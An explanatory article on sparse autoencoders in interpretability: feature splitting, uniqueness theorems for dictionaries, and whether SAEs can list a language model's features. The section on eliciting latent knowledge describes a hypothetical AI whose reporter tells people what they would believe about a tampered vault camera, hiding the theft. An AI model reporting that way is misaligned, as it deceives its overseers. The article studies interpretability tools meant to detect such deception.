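# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether they can list the facts a language model represents

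## What a sparse autoencoder does and why people hoped it would list what a model knows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned parts. People can often say what a part stands for, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or the word "the" in mathematical prose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, turned to SAEs because single neurons were hard to interpret. Some also hoped that SAEs would produce a full list of what a model represents.

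The features an SAE finds depend on its size. A small SAE might have a few features for technical writing, while a larger one trained on the same model may have separate features for machine learning, abstract algebra and field theory. This is called feature splitting. Because the list of features changes with the size of the SAE, it is unclear whether any of the lists describes the model itself or is a product of the method.

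### Activations and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, and later layers use those numbers to predict the next token. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream, the main channel between layers. Any information the model has computed about the text so far, such as that it is in French or that a quotation is still open, must be encoded in those numbers.

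Individual neurons in a language model are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One of the team also scored neurons and SAE units for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the scorer could not even guess what it was for.

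The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in activation space. When two features are present with strengths $a$ and $b$, the activation is $a$ times the first direction plus $b$ times the second. A space of 768 dimensions can fit only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network in superposition uses the nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features.

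Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. It represented more of them when they were usually absent. Rarity matters because features packed this way can be confused when several are on at once. Suppose five directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is on at strength 1. Measured against the five directions, the resulting vector scores 1 on its own, 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 from every score and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are on, the same procedure misses both and reports the one between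 them, which is off.

So superposition helps only if such collisions are uncommon, which they probably are in language. Elhage and colleagues point out that models know about people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. But their demonstration used small networks and synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real models.

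### The autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, one can try to recover that set from the activations. This is generally impossible, because there are far more feature strengths to find than numbers in an activation. Knowing that nearly all the strengths are zero makes it possible, but solving the problem exactly is still computationally intractable. An SAE solves it approximately. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to stronger algorithms because SAEs scale to billions of examples, and because a stronger algorithm might recover information that the model itself cannot use.

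An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector of $n$ numbers, and $f(x)$ is a list of $m$ numbers, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these $m$ numbers to zero and allows no negatives. Each of the $m$ units is called a latent, and it is active, or fires, when its activation value $f_i(x)$ is above zero. Each latent adds its decoder direction, the vector $d_i$, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its activation value. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and $m$ is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers dispute whether the SAE's latents correspond to the language model's features.

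Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using too many latents, and the researcher sets its weight $\lambda$.

In a made-up example with two-number activations, a dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal text and (−0.6, −0.8) for computer code. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, subtracts 0.5 and sets negative results to zero. A French contract produces $x = (3, 1)$. The French latent's activation is 2.5, the legal latent's is 0.5 and the code latent's is 0, so the reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5) and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the penalty $S$ is the sum of the latent activations, it equals 3, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

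Leaving the legal latent off would give a reconstruction of (2.5, 0), with an error of 1.25 and a loss of 1.5, which is higher than the loss with it on. If $\lambda$ is 2, however, the loss is 6.5 with the legal latent and 6.25 without it. The same activation therefore counts as French legal text under one setting and as plain French under the other, even though the language model is the same.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reviews the common variants. The original kind uses the ReLU function, which sets negatives to zero, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of activation values used above. Ideally, the penalty would apply to L0, the number of active latents, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 substitute shrinks every activation value. For a single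 latent with a direction of length 1, the best value under the penalty is the true strength minus $\lambda/2$. Training can also reduce the L1 penalty by making the activation values tiny and the decoder directions enormous, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the directions at length 1.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest values for each token. With $k = 1$ and no subtraction in the encoder, the contract would become (3, 0, 0). Every token keeps the same number of values, however simple or complicated it is. A variant called BatchTopK relaxes this during training by fixing the total for a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Thresholds of 0.6 would give (3, 1, 0), without the shrinkage. JumpReLU training penalises L0 itself, using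 an approximate gradient, but the researcher cannot set the sparsity directly and has to search for a setting that produces the desired level.

In all of these recipes, the loss rewards short and accurate descriptions. It doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that short descriptions will be the meaningful ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure the quality of a dictionary. They didn't find a satisfactory one, so they relied on a mixture of measurements and on inspecting the features themselves.

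### Reading and comparing latents

Training does not label the latents. To label one, a researcher gathers the passages on which it fires and looks for what they have in common. When there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers give this job to a language model. Bricken and colleagues showed Anthropic's Claude examples of tokens on which a latent fired and asked for an explanation to use as the label. Claude then predicted, from the explanation alone, how strongly the latent would fire on new tokens. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, and latents scored well above neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested labels on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, their labels averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

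A label only approximately describes when a latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data but 81% of the tokens on which their "Arabic script" latent fires. That share is 98% where the latent fires strongly and 25% where it barely fires. The latent also stays at zero on several instances of the common prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fires instead, so a zero on this latent alone doesn't show that the text contains no Arabic.

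A latent might also capture some regularity in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues tested this with the Arabic latent and found that removing its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, while holding it at its highest observed value pushed the generated text towards Arabic. Because the SAE was trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, these effects are decent evidence that the latent corresponds to something the model uses.

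Comparing two dictionaries takes a little more care, because latents come in no particular order: shuffle them and the SAE computes exactly the same function. The usual method compares decoder directions by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d, e) = \frac{d \cdot e}{\|d\|\,\|e\|},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Leask and colleagues look up, for each latent in one dictionary, the most similar latent in the other, and treat the two as related if the similarity passes a threshold. After some exploration they chose 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 and 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2, a Google model. Paulo and Belrose instead pair latents one to one, using a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. They count a latent as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both lead to the same partner, each with a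 similarity of at least 0.7. In practice they found that one-to-one pairing and nearest-neighbour lookup gave almost the same counts.

A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never be that close, so a match at this level is not a coincidence, but the two directions still differ noticeably. At 0.4 the angle is 66 degrees. The measured share of latents that two dictionaries have in common depends partly on the similarity threshold, though less so in Paulo and Belrose's data, where similarities cluster into a high group and a low group. The method also requires both dictionaries to describe the same activation space. To compare latents from two separately trained language models, Bricken and colleagues instead correlated activation values over the same text, and found a counterpart to the Arabic latent with a correlation of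 0.91.

### The hope for a complete list

If a network had one feature per neuron, anyone could go through all its features by going through its neurons. Superposition makes this impossible, and Elhage and colleagues wanted to recover the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features". Researchers could then make claims about every feature in a model, which they thought was the most promising way to rule out harmful behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. Testing cannot rule it out because it covers only the inputs that someone tries.

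*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) contains the most quoted statement of this hope. For safety, people would like to claim that "a model will never lie". Machine learning results usually describe average behaviour over a known range of inputs, but this claim would have to hold in the worst case, on inputs nobody has seen. Going through a complete set of features might substitute for checking all of the model's behaviour. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and wrote that it had a significant chance of not working.

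Even supporters of the approach did not think a list of features would be enough. Elhage and colleagues note that a model that represents the world will represent deception, because the world has deception in it. Finding a feature for deceptive behaviour would therefore prove little. A useful claim would be subtler, for example that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. The list was meant to supply the features that such claims cover.

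The list seemed attainable because Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features", which training would return if the dictionary could be as large as one liked. Smaller dictionaries would cover the same ground with less specific latents, much as a small-scale map shows one town where a larger one shows its districts. On this view, feature splitting is almost good news, because the exact dictionary size matters less than one might fear and a small dictionary can summarise a large one. In the same paper, they left open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

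The conjecture can be tested using a definition from Leask and colleagues, who call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. An inventory of what a model represents would need all three properties.

Uniqueness means that different training runs on the same model produce the same list. Suppose one run yields a latent for flattery and another does not. An auditor who had only the second dictionary would report that the model has no such feature, when the latent was missing only by chance. Paulo and Belrose observe that the hopes of Elhage and colleagues and of Olah seem to presuppose a single objective decomposition, so they set out to test for one.

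Completeness probably matters most for ruling things out, though, because checking every entry on a list doesn't show what the list omits. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Their largest recovered 94.5%, but the missing 5.5% could include a rare feature that matters a great deal. They warn against taking much comfort from such percentages, because they expect a long tail of features in which each further gain requires more latents than the last.

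Atomic units do not break down into simpler units of the same kind. If a dictionary has one latent for French contracts and another for French poems, but none for French itself, someone searching for "French" would have to know which compound latents include it. This seems the least serious of the failures, provided there is a reliable way to split the compounds into their parts. Without one, nobody can count the entries or say that two lists with different compounds agree.

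### Eliciting latent knowledge

A related problem in AI safety shows why someone might badly want such an inventory. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a high-security vault containing a diamond. One component predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out whichever sequence leads to footage that people like. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have registered the doctoring in some form, so in an intuitive sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train the system to report this.

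One could attach a reporter, a component that takes in the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. But this training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms, while a human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers are identical on the training cases, so training does not favor the honest one. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the simulator even scores higher, because it copies them. The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and nobody has correct answers to train on for those cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, sees the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of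 the world and a human's.

It would help to define what the predictor knows without relying on human answers. Christiano and colleagues do this by stipulation in their main test case, where the predictor is a Bayes net (a set of variables linked by probabilities) and the tampering must show up somewhere in those variables. The variables in a real network are not already identified, and a dictionary of features looks like a way to identify them. SAE training uses the network's activations and no human judgments about what happened in the vault, so human mistakes about the vault cannot enter at that stage. One could then say that the model knows the camera is compromised when the dictionary entry for that fact is active, and check any reporter against that entry.

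However, people still have to label the latents. A latent for "the diamond is in the vault" and a latent for "the camera shows a diamond" would fire on the same footage in every case that people can judge, so someone labelling latents from examples could not tell them apart. The model's variables may also divide the world differently from ours. In one of Christiano and colleagues' illustrations, the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, and one has to compute from these variables whether the diamond is in the vault. A complete list of the model's variables could therefore omit the fact people wanted. A separate problem is that a model can have a concept of diamonds without representing where this diamond is.

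Evidence on whether a canonical list exists comes partly from mathematics, which gives conditions for a sparse description to be unique, and from constructed cases where the true features are known. The rest comes from real models, where researchers vary the dictionary size or the seed, the number that fixes an SAE's random starting weights, and count the latents that reappear. In one early measurement, on Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from two different seeds shared only 30% of their latents.

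## Mathematical conditions for a unique sparse description

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents for several reasons. One dictionary may allow more than one sparse description of the same activation. The activations may fit more than one dictionary equally well. Or only one dictionary may fit, but training fails to find it. Researchers in dictionary learning, a field older than SAEs, treat these as separate problems, and the first two have fairly clear answers.

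The uniqueness theorems apply only to data that are sparse sums of fixed directions. They give conditions under which someone could recover those directions from the data alone.

### Whether a dictionary determines the codes

The code $z$ for an input is the list of latent activation values, and the support of the code is the set of active latents. A code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its values are nonzero. If the columns of the matrix $D$ are the decoder directions, the code $z$ produces the activation $Dz$ (ignoring the constant $b_{dec}$).

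Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. The activation (3, 4) can then be written exactly as 3 units of French plus 4 of legal text, or as 5 units of French legal text. Both codes are 2-sparse, meaning they use at most two latents, so the dictionary does not determine which latents are active. A limit of one latent per input would allow only the second code.

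The spark condition rules out such ties:

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'.$$

When the dictionary has at least $2k$ directions, this condition means that no direction in any set of $2k$ is a linear combination of the others. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary meets the condition if activations have at least $2k$ dimensions. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, which allows up to 384 active latents.

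However, the spark condition covers only exact ties. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are technically independent, but a little noise is enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property (RIP) puts a number on this. A dictionary has the property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. In words, a sparse code and the activation it produces have nearly the same length. The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ nonzero values, so if the property holds for $2k$-sparse vectors with $\delta$ below 1, two codes whose activations are $\epsilon$ apart are themselves at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ apart. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives uniqueness.

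For two directions of length 1, $\delta$ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.99, raising one latent by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the code by 1.41 but the activation by only 0.14. A reconstruction error of that size could therefore hide a change in the code ten times as large.

Checking a large dictionary directly is infeasible because there are too many possible supports: more than $10^{96}$ for 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time. Deciding whether a dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and probably none exists.

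### Whether the data determine the dictionary

If the dictionary is also unknown, a sparse description can be unique only up to the order and scale of the dictionary's directions, because doubling a direction and halving its activation values leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved an early uniqueness theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. Hillar and Sommer (2011) restate it in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* The theorem requires the data to contain every possible set of $k$ active directions at least $k+1$ times, with strengths varied enough to avoid accidental alignments. Any dictionary that describes the data equally sparsely and meets the same conditions must then be the original one. For 100 directions with 3 active at a time, there are 161,700 such sets, so the theorem requires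 at least 646,800 examples.

When $k = 2$, all inputs that combine French with legal text lie in one plane, and all inputs that combine French with poetry lie in another. Given enough examples from one plane, any alternative dictionary must represent several of them with the same pair of its own directions, so that pair must span the same plane. The two planes meet only along the French direction, so the alternative dictionary must also contain that direction.

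Aharon and colleagues had to assume that the alternative dictionary was well behaved, which training does not guarantee. Hillar and Sommer dropped that assumption. They showed that the same 646,800 examples are enough for a given dictionary when the strengths are drawn at random. They also constructed a fixed set of codes that works for every dictionary meeting the spark condition, but it requires about 78 billion examples in this case.

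Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noisy data, where the error in the recovered directions is proportional to the noise. They also showed that the data don't have to include most of the possible supports. For example, nine features can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with only the three rows and three columns as supports. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and its column, so these six supports can replace all 84 possible ones. The data must still include many examples of each of the six.

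Their theorem also covers dictionaries that are too large, but its guarantee weakens quickly. If each feature appears in $r$ of the supports, each surplus latent can reduce the number of guaranteed features by up to $r-1$. With 4,096 true features, 40 active at a time and each in 40 supports, the guarantee no longer covers any features after 105 surplus latents, when the dictionary is less than 3% too large.

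The error tolerance must also be small enough to rule out other dictionaries. Suppose two features never occur together, and each has strength 1 when it occurs, along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another dictionary could use the single vector (0.5, 0.5) for both, with an error of 0.71 each time. If the tolerance allows an error that large, this dictionary also fits the data, and neither original direction can be recovered. The conditions in all of these theorems are sufficient, but whether they are necessary remains open, so data that fail them might still determine a dictionary.

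### Rivals with a different size or sparsity

The classical theorems mostly compare dictionaries whose size and sparsity are known. For a language model nobody knows either, and the obvious worry is that a quite different dictionary of another size would describe the activations just as well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) address this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activations are exactly

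$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i,$$

where at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero and none is negative. They call the $a_i$ atomic directions and $K$ the description length, and they require the lower half of the restricted isometry property, $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every $2K$-sparse $v$, with $\gamma$ above zero. This makes the code unique once the dictionary is known. Any rival must meet the same requirement at its own sparsity.

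The data must also be "rich", meaning that for every set of $K$ atoms, the strengths that occur cannot all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. With two atoms, strengths that fill a patch of the plane meet this condition, but strengths that are always equal do not, because they lie on one line.

Peng and colleagues call a rival dictionary efficient if it has the same size and description length as the atomic dictionary, a shorter description length, or fewer directions and a description length below $2K$. Under Theorem 1, the only efficient dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly is the atomic one, up to the order of its directions. A smaller exact rival must therefore use at least $2K$ directions on some input. The theorem does not exclude exact rivals that are larger and no sparser, such as the atomic dictionary with an added direction that no input uses.

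The proof begins with any set of $K$ atoms. The rival dictionary has finitely many supports, and richness means that finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces cannot cover the space these atoms span. One of the rival's supports must therefore span the whole space, so the rival needs at least $K$ directions per input. If the rival has the same size and description length as the original, intersecting the spans isolates the individual directions, as with the French planes above.

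The remaining case is a smaller rival with a description length $k$ below $2K$. The proof links each atom to the rival directions needed to build it. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is linearly independent, so it links to at least as many rival directions as it has members. Any group of up to $K$ atoms can be built from the directions in a single support of the rival, so it links to at most $2K-1$ directions. Peng and colleagues use these two facts to prove that every group of atoms links to at least as many rival directions as it has members. By Hall's theorem, each atom can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival cannot be smaller.

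Their informal example is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" to save space. To describe a lone tree, the person then needs "sidewalktree" and a second invented word, "nosidewalk". This vocabulary is no smaller than one with "sidewalk" and "tree", and the description of a lone tree is longer.

For most choices of atomic directions, a smaller rival can need far more than twice as many directions per input. Another of their theorems shows that an exact rival of size $M'$ needs at least $1 + (d-1)(M-M')/M$ directions on some input, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, an exact rival that is 10% smaller would need at least 78, however small $K$ is.

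### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Real SAEs are not exact, and they are probably much smaller than the number of features a model has. Theorem 2 concerns such undersized dictionaries. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let the tail mass $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. An SAE of size $m$ recovers every atom with

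$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery here has two parts. Some decoder direction has a cosine similarity with $a_i$ above a chosen level, and the same latent fires on nearly the same inputs as the atom.

A unique sparse description requires exactly $K$ atoms to be active on every input. The combinations of their strengths must cover the whole range without large gaps or spikes, and no atom may be active only when another particular atom is also active. The SAE must use the same $K$, and its reconstruction error must be within a constant factor of the best possible.

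The argument compares the SAE with a dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms. This dictionary's error is at most $K\,T(m)$, so a well-trained SAE's error cannot be much larger. If atom $i$ is common compared with this error, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most of the supports containing it. Peng and colleagues show that for each such support, one set of latents spans nearly the same space as the atoms in that support, and intersecting these spaces leaves a latent close to $a_i$. As the dictionary grows, the tail shrinks and the guarantee extends to more atoms while still covering the earlier ones. If the same atoms underlie two datasets, SAEs trained on them should also share the atoms that are common in both.

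The guarantee is numerically weak. If an atom's prevalence falls with the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of $m$, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many. The expressions in the proof also make the constant $C$ larger than $10^{77}$ at $K = 32$, the smallest sparsity in the SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained, so the inequality guarantees nothing for a dictionary of any practical size. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their simulated SAEs recover a much larger share of the atoms. The result is useful for its qualitative prediction that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

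### Parents and children

Theorem 2 does not apply to an atom for dogs and an atom for animals, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". Theorem 3 covers a simple version of this case, in which atoms come in families of one parent and two children, and whenever a family is active, the parent and exactly one child are active. An SAE then recovers all three members of each sufficiently common family, with the tail now counted over the families beyond the first $m/3$. Peng and colleagues write that the result extends to more than two children.

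The theorem promises less than Theorem 2 does, because it covers only the inputs on which each latent fires. The directions are not unique, as one can see from the identity

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i),$$

where $i$ is the parent, $j$ is a child and $\lambda$ is any number that is not negative.

Let the animal direction be (1, 0) and the dog direction (0, 1), and take a text about a dog with strengths 2 and 1. The activation is (2, 1). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the animal strength becomes 2.5 and the dog direction becomes (−0.5, 1). The sum is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1), which is again (2, 1). On a text about a cat, the dog latent is off and the animal latent has its old value. Both versions fire on exactly the same inputs with the same number of active latents, and no activation is negative. (Rescaling the new dog direction to length 1 changes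 nothing important.)

The two dog directions have a cosine similarity of 0.89. With $\lambda = 1.1$ it would be 0.67, just below the usual threshold of 0.7. A comparison of decoder directions would then count the two dog latents as different, although they fire on the same texts. Some of the measured disagreement between dictionaries could be of this kind, which is harmless if you only want to know which latents fire. It matters more if you use the direction to change the model's behaviour, because adding the new dog direction also removes some "animal".

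A negative $\lambda$ would do more harm. With $\lambda = -2$, the animal strength on the dog text becomes $2 - 2 = 0$ and the dog direction becomes (2, 1), so the general latent does not activate on the dog text. Theorem 3 rules this out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. If some text has an animal strength of 0.1 and a dog strength of 1, $\lambda = -2$ would give the animal latent an activation of −1.9, which is not allowed. If "animal" were always exactly twice as strong as "dog", the general latent could miss every dog. The guarantee that parent latents still activate on text about their children therefore depends on how strengths vary inside the model, which the theorem cannot establish.

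### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Peng and colleagues include the restricted isometry condition in their definition of a dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show that without this condition, there is a dictionary for which any encoder has an equally accurate and equally sparse alternative that sometimes activates different latents (Theorem 3.2). Two training runs could therefore produce autoencoders that have the same directions but activate different latents on a given input.

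In two dimensions with two active latents, the construction contains the pair of directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a second pair, such as (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is 3 units of each direction in the first pair, or about 2.24 units of each in the second. One encoder can use the first pair and another the second, so their codes for this activation share no latents.

The theorem proves that an extreme case exists. In the general construction, all the directions lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions, which would be strange for a dictionary trained on activations with hundreds of dimensions. The theorem shows that a dictionary can be stable without its codes being stable, but not that ordinary SAEs have this problem to the same degree.

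Checking the full isometry condition takes too much computation, so Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that applies only to supports that occur in the data. For any two inputs, the combined set of latents active on either one must satisfy the isometry inequality. Researchers can estimate this from samples, but any conclusion holds only for the distribution the samples came from.

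Their Theorem 3.6 applies to two SAEs of the same size that meet this condition and reconstruct every input with an error of at most $\epsilon$. It also requires that each latent be the only one shared by some pair of observed supports, and that the strengths on each support vary in all directions. Then a single reordering of one SAE's latents, with sign changes where needed, brings both its directions and its codes close to those of the other. The remaining differences shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

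Both groups checked their mathematics in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. Nelson and colleagues found a gap this way. Their original assumption ensured varied examples of each support in the first SAE, but the proof needed varied examples that also shared one support in the second. They fixed this with a stronger assumption, though their Lean proof leaves out the step that derives such examples from it. A Lean proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so experiments must test whether those premises hold for a language model.

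### Do real activations meet the assumptions?

**Exact sparsity.** The atomic theory requires every activation to be exactly a sparse sum, but SAEs always leave some error. This error could consist of rare atoms that a larger dictionary would pick up, or it could have a structure that is not a sparse sum of directions. The size of the error does not distinguish the two cases.

The richness condition in Theorem 1 requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur in some possible input. This is almost certainly false for language if taken literally, since no word begins with both "a" and "b". The later theorems have weaker conditions, but hierarchies also violate the richness condition of Nelson and colleagues, because two supports that share "dog" also share "animal". Theorem 3 handles one level of hierarchy, in which a parent never appears without a child, but real categories have many levels,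 and people also write about animals in general without mentioning a specific kind.

**A known description length.** Nobody knows $K$ for a real model, or whether a single $K$ suits both a one-line greeting and a legal brief. Peng and colleagues found some tolerance for a wrong $K$ in simulations, but they conclude that choosing it well is important. The theorem holds $K$ fixed, but their main experiments raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. They also repeated the tests with 128 throughout.

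Theorem 3.6 applies only when the error is below a maximum. For activations of length 1 and 40 active latents, that maximum is roughly 0.7% of the activation's length at most, even with a perfectly conditioned dictionary and the most favourable codes. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary TopK SAEs with 40 active latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured a mean squared error of 0.166. This means a typical error of about 41% of the length, which is about 60 times too large. The theorem explains why lower error and better-separated directions should help, but its guarantee does not cover SAEs like these.

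A unique best dictionary is useful only if training finds it. Hillar and Sommer leave open when dictionary learning converges, since its loss can have many local minima. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* gives conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the objective for K-SVD, a popular algorithm that predates SAEs. A run that starts close enough could then settle there, but SAE training normally starts from random weights. Theorem 2 requires only an error within a constant factor of the optimum, but the optimum is unknown, so researchers cannot tell whether a particular SAE qualifies.

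An SAE's encoder can fail to find sparse codes even when its dictionary nearly determines them. On noiseless synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs that allowed negative activations. The matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.94, but the active latents overlapped by only 49%. A slower search for sparse codes, using the same dictionaries, raised the overlap to 91%.

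Disagreement between two SAEs does not show that a model lacks a unique dictionary, because the wrong sparsity, high error or poor training could each cause it. Agreement is better evidence, and Peng and colleagues find a good deal of it across dictionary sizes and datasets. But agreement does not prove that atoms exist, because strong regularities in the data might lead different SAEs to the same directions anyway. Even if the atomic theory is correct, Theorem 2 guarantees the common features first, so a dictionary may still omit rare ones.

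## How the sparsity penalty splits, merges and absorbs features

SAE training minimises a loss, and a dictionary of the wrong features sometimes has a lower loss than a dictionary of the true ones. Researchers can show this with synthetic data, because they choose the true features and can compare them with the features the SAE learns.

### Composition

Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, two of which are active on a blue square. A dictionary with one latent for every coloured shape has nine, and only one is active on a blue square. The larger dictionary has latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, but none for blue itself.

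Suppose blue is the direction (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), each at strength 1, so a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). Separate latents for blue and square reconstruct this activation exactly with two values of 1, so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2. A single blue-square latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, with one value of 1.41, so L0 falls to 1 and the L1 penalty to 1.41.

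The main limit on combining features is the size of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if represented separately, but 100 if each colour-shape pair has its own. The extra 80 could instead represent features that the dictionary leaves out, so combined latents should appear mostly for common combinations.

Varying strengths also reduce the benefit of combining features, though not always. If blue has strength 1 and square 0.5, the best reconstruction from the blue-square latent alone is (0.75, 0.75), with a squared error of 0.125. A dictionary with latents for both "blue square" and "blue" can reconstruct (1, 0.5) exactly, with activations of 0.71 and 0.5. The L1 norm is then 1.21, compared with 1.5 for separate "blue" and "square" latents. L0 is 2 either way, so the combination is better only under an L1 penalty.

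### Composed features in a toy model

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn such combinations. Each input contained one of two x features and one of two y features, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two numbers, with the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on those two numbers, using an L1 penalty.

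When the two active features always had equal strength, most latents pointed between an x feature and a y feature, mixing the two. Few settings produced latents close to the exact diagonals, which correspond to equal pairs, but only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings learned any true feature. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty weight.

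The equal-strength result is weak evidence because all the data lie on the diagonals, so the pairs are arguably the true features of that dataset. Lawrence made this point in a comment on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, and Anders agreed. Lawrence similarly explained the other result by saying that the diagonals are the principal directions of a uniformly filled square, but that can't be right because such a square has the same variance in every direction.

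The L1 penalty explains it better. For strengths $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $a + b$ with the true features and $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger strength with the diagonals. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, these average 1 and 0.94, so the penalty slightly favours the diagonals. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly with at most two active latents, as would many others. Sparsity alone could not have identified the original features, because the spark condition requires at least four dimensions for two active features and this network had two.

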